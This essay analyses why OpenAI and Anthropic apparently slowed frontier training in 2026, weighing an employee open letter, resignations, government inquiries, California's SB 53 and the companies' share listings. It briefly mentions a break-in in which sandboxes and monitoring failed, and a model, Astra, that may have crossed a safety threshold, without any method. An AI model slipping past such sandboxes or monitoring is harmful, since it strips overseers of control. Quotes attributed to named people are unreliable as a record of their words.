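In late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed an open letter calling for a way to slow AI development, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes one signatory who wanted to use the extra time for much better interpretability, outside audits of AI companies and the automation of alignment research.

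Labs have good reason to listen because they compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi suspects that some recruits mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, but other companies might respond even to insincere praise.

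OpenAI's August measures match the break-in more closely than the letter. They dealt with sandboxes and monitoring, which had failed in the break-in, while the letter asked for coordination across the industry. The timing doesn't show which of the two prompted the changes, because OpenAI acted soon after both.

Anthropic's later decision to move people into alignment is closer to what the letter's supporters wanted. It also followed a wave of public resignations in September. One of the researchers who resigned, Jacob Coxon, had worked at both companies and accused them of "gambling with our lives". In the same week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other labs.

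Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed the letter, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so it was more than pressure from employees on their leaders. Pachocki wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The people who decide how a lab uses its computing may have changed their own minds.

However, leaders' conviction alone doesn't seem to have been enough. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. Over the following year, OpenAI still refused the Superalignment team much of its promised computing. Leaders who worried about safety may have needed an accident before they could justify the cost to everyone else.

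### Did governments cause it?

Most of the official investigations began too late to explain the August changes. Senator Hawley's inquiry began in September, and California sued in November. The FTC's investigation may have started early enough, but neither company mentioned it when explaining its changes. Investigators could have influenced the later moves, especially at OpenAI.

The timing is weaker evidence against laws as the cause. SB 53 had applied since January, and the EU gained its enforcement powers in August, the month OpenAI announced its pause. But SB 53 also applied to Google, Meta and xAI, which announced nothing similar, so it can't by itself explain the change at the other two companies.

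SB 53 could still have been part of the cause. The California law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, and OpenAI's framework set the threshold that Astra may have crossed. Once OpenAI suspected this, ignoring the framework could have brought a fine as well as bad publicity. The fines are small compared with the cost of stopping a frontier training run, so the legal threat was probably a minor consideration. The framework may have mattered more than the law, because managers knew from it in advance which result should worry them.

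It is harder to tell whether fear of stricter laws motivated the labs. A company might slow down to persuade politicians that it doesn't need regulating, but OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have wanted at least some common rules. Altman said in July that he had told White House officials that the industry needed to pace AI development, and Amodei asked Congress for binding rules in the essay where he announced the training delay. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained of having to choose between safety and speed without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

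### Did share listings cause it?

Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public, and Anthropic listed on 19 November in an offering that raised $81 billion. A company about to list has good reason to secure its systems, since the theft of a model could ruin the share sale. Anthropic's prospectus described the training delay as a way to protect its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who stole them could run the model without paying Anthropic, so investors would care about protecting them even if they cared little about alignment.

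Tech Trenches suggests a less flattering connection. Anthropic listed the delay as a risk to investors on 26 October, then presented it as leadership on safety 11 days after its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

A stock market listing can push a lab away from safety work as well as toward it. OpenAI connected the end of its preparedness team with its preparations for a listing, and investors usually want new products quickly. In the Fortune interview that Mint reported, Altman said he would be willing to tell investors that the company had to act "extremely against your financial interest" for the good of humanity. He could say this more easily before a listing than after one. Amodei has already described some of Anthropic's setbacks in launching models as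 "costly delays", according to Scripps News, and the company now has to answer to public shareholders.

### How to tell the causes apart

Comparing labs doesn't easily show what caused the changes, because the labs that changed most also differed in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had serious accidents, but they were also preparing to list their shares, while Google's parent company has been public for years. If Google had an accident like OpenAI's and then paused its training, that would be good evidence that accidents cause such changes. If it made similar changes just before a new legal deadline, without an accident, law would become a more convincing explanation.

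How long the shift lasts would also help show what caused it. Work prompted by an accident should shrink once the lab has fixed the problem, and most of Anthropic's spring reassignments did end when teams met their targets. Work required by law should continue for as long as the law is in force. If Anthropic's extra alignment staff went back to building models after the January training run began, its alignment programme would have grown for only a few months.

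The companies' internal records would be better evidence of why they moved people and computing than their public statements are. A dated request for computing could show that managers approved an alignment project before the break-in, or that they rejected it in June and accepted it in August. Investigators could ask for these records, and embedded evaluators could ask researchers which projects they had proposed earlier and what reasons managers gave for rejecting them.

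Anthropic could also measure safety's share of its research computing again. The share was 6% in July, before the company's August changes and later staff moves. A much higher share next spring would suggest that the changes and moves had given safety research more computing, rather than only improving security.
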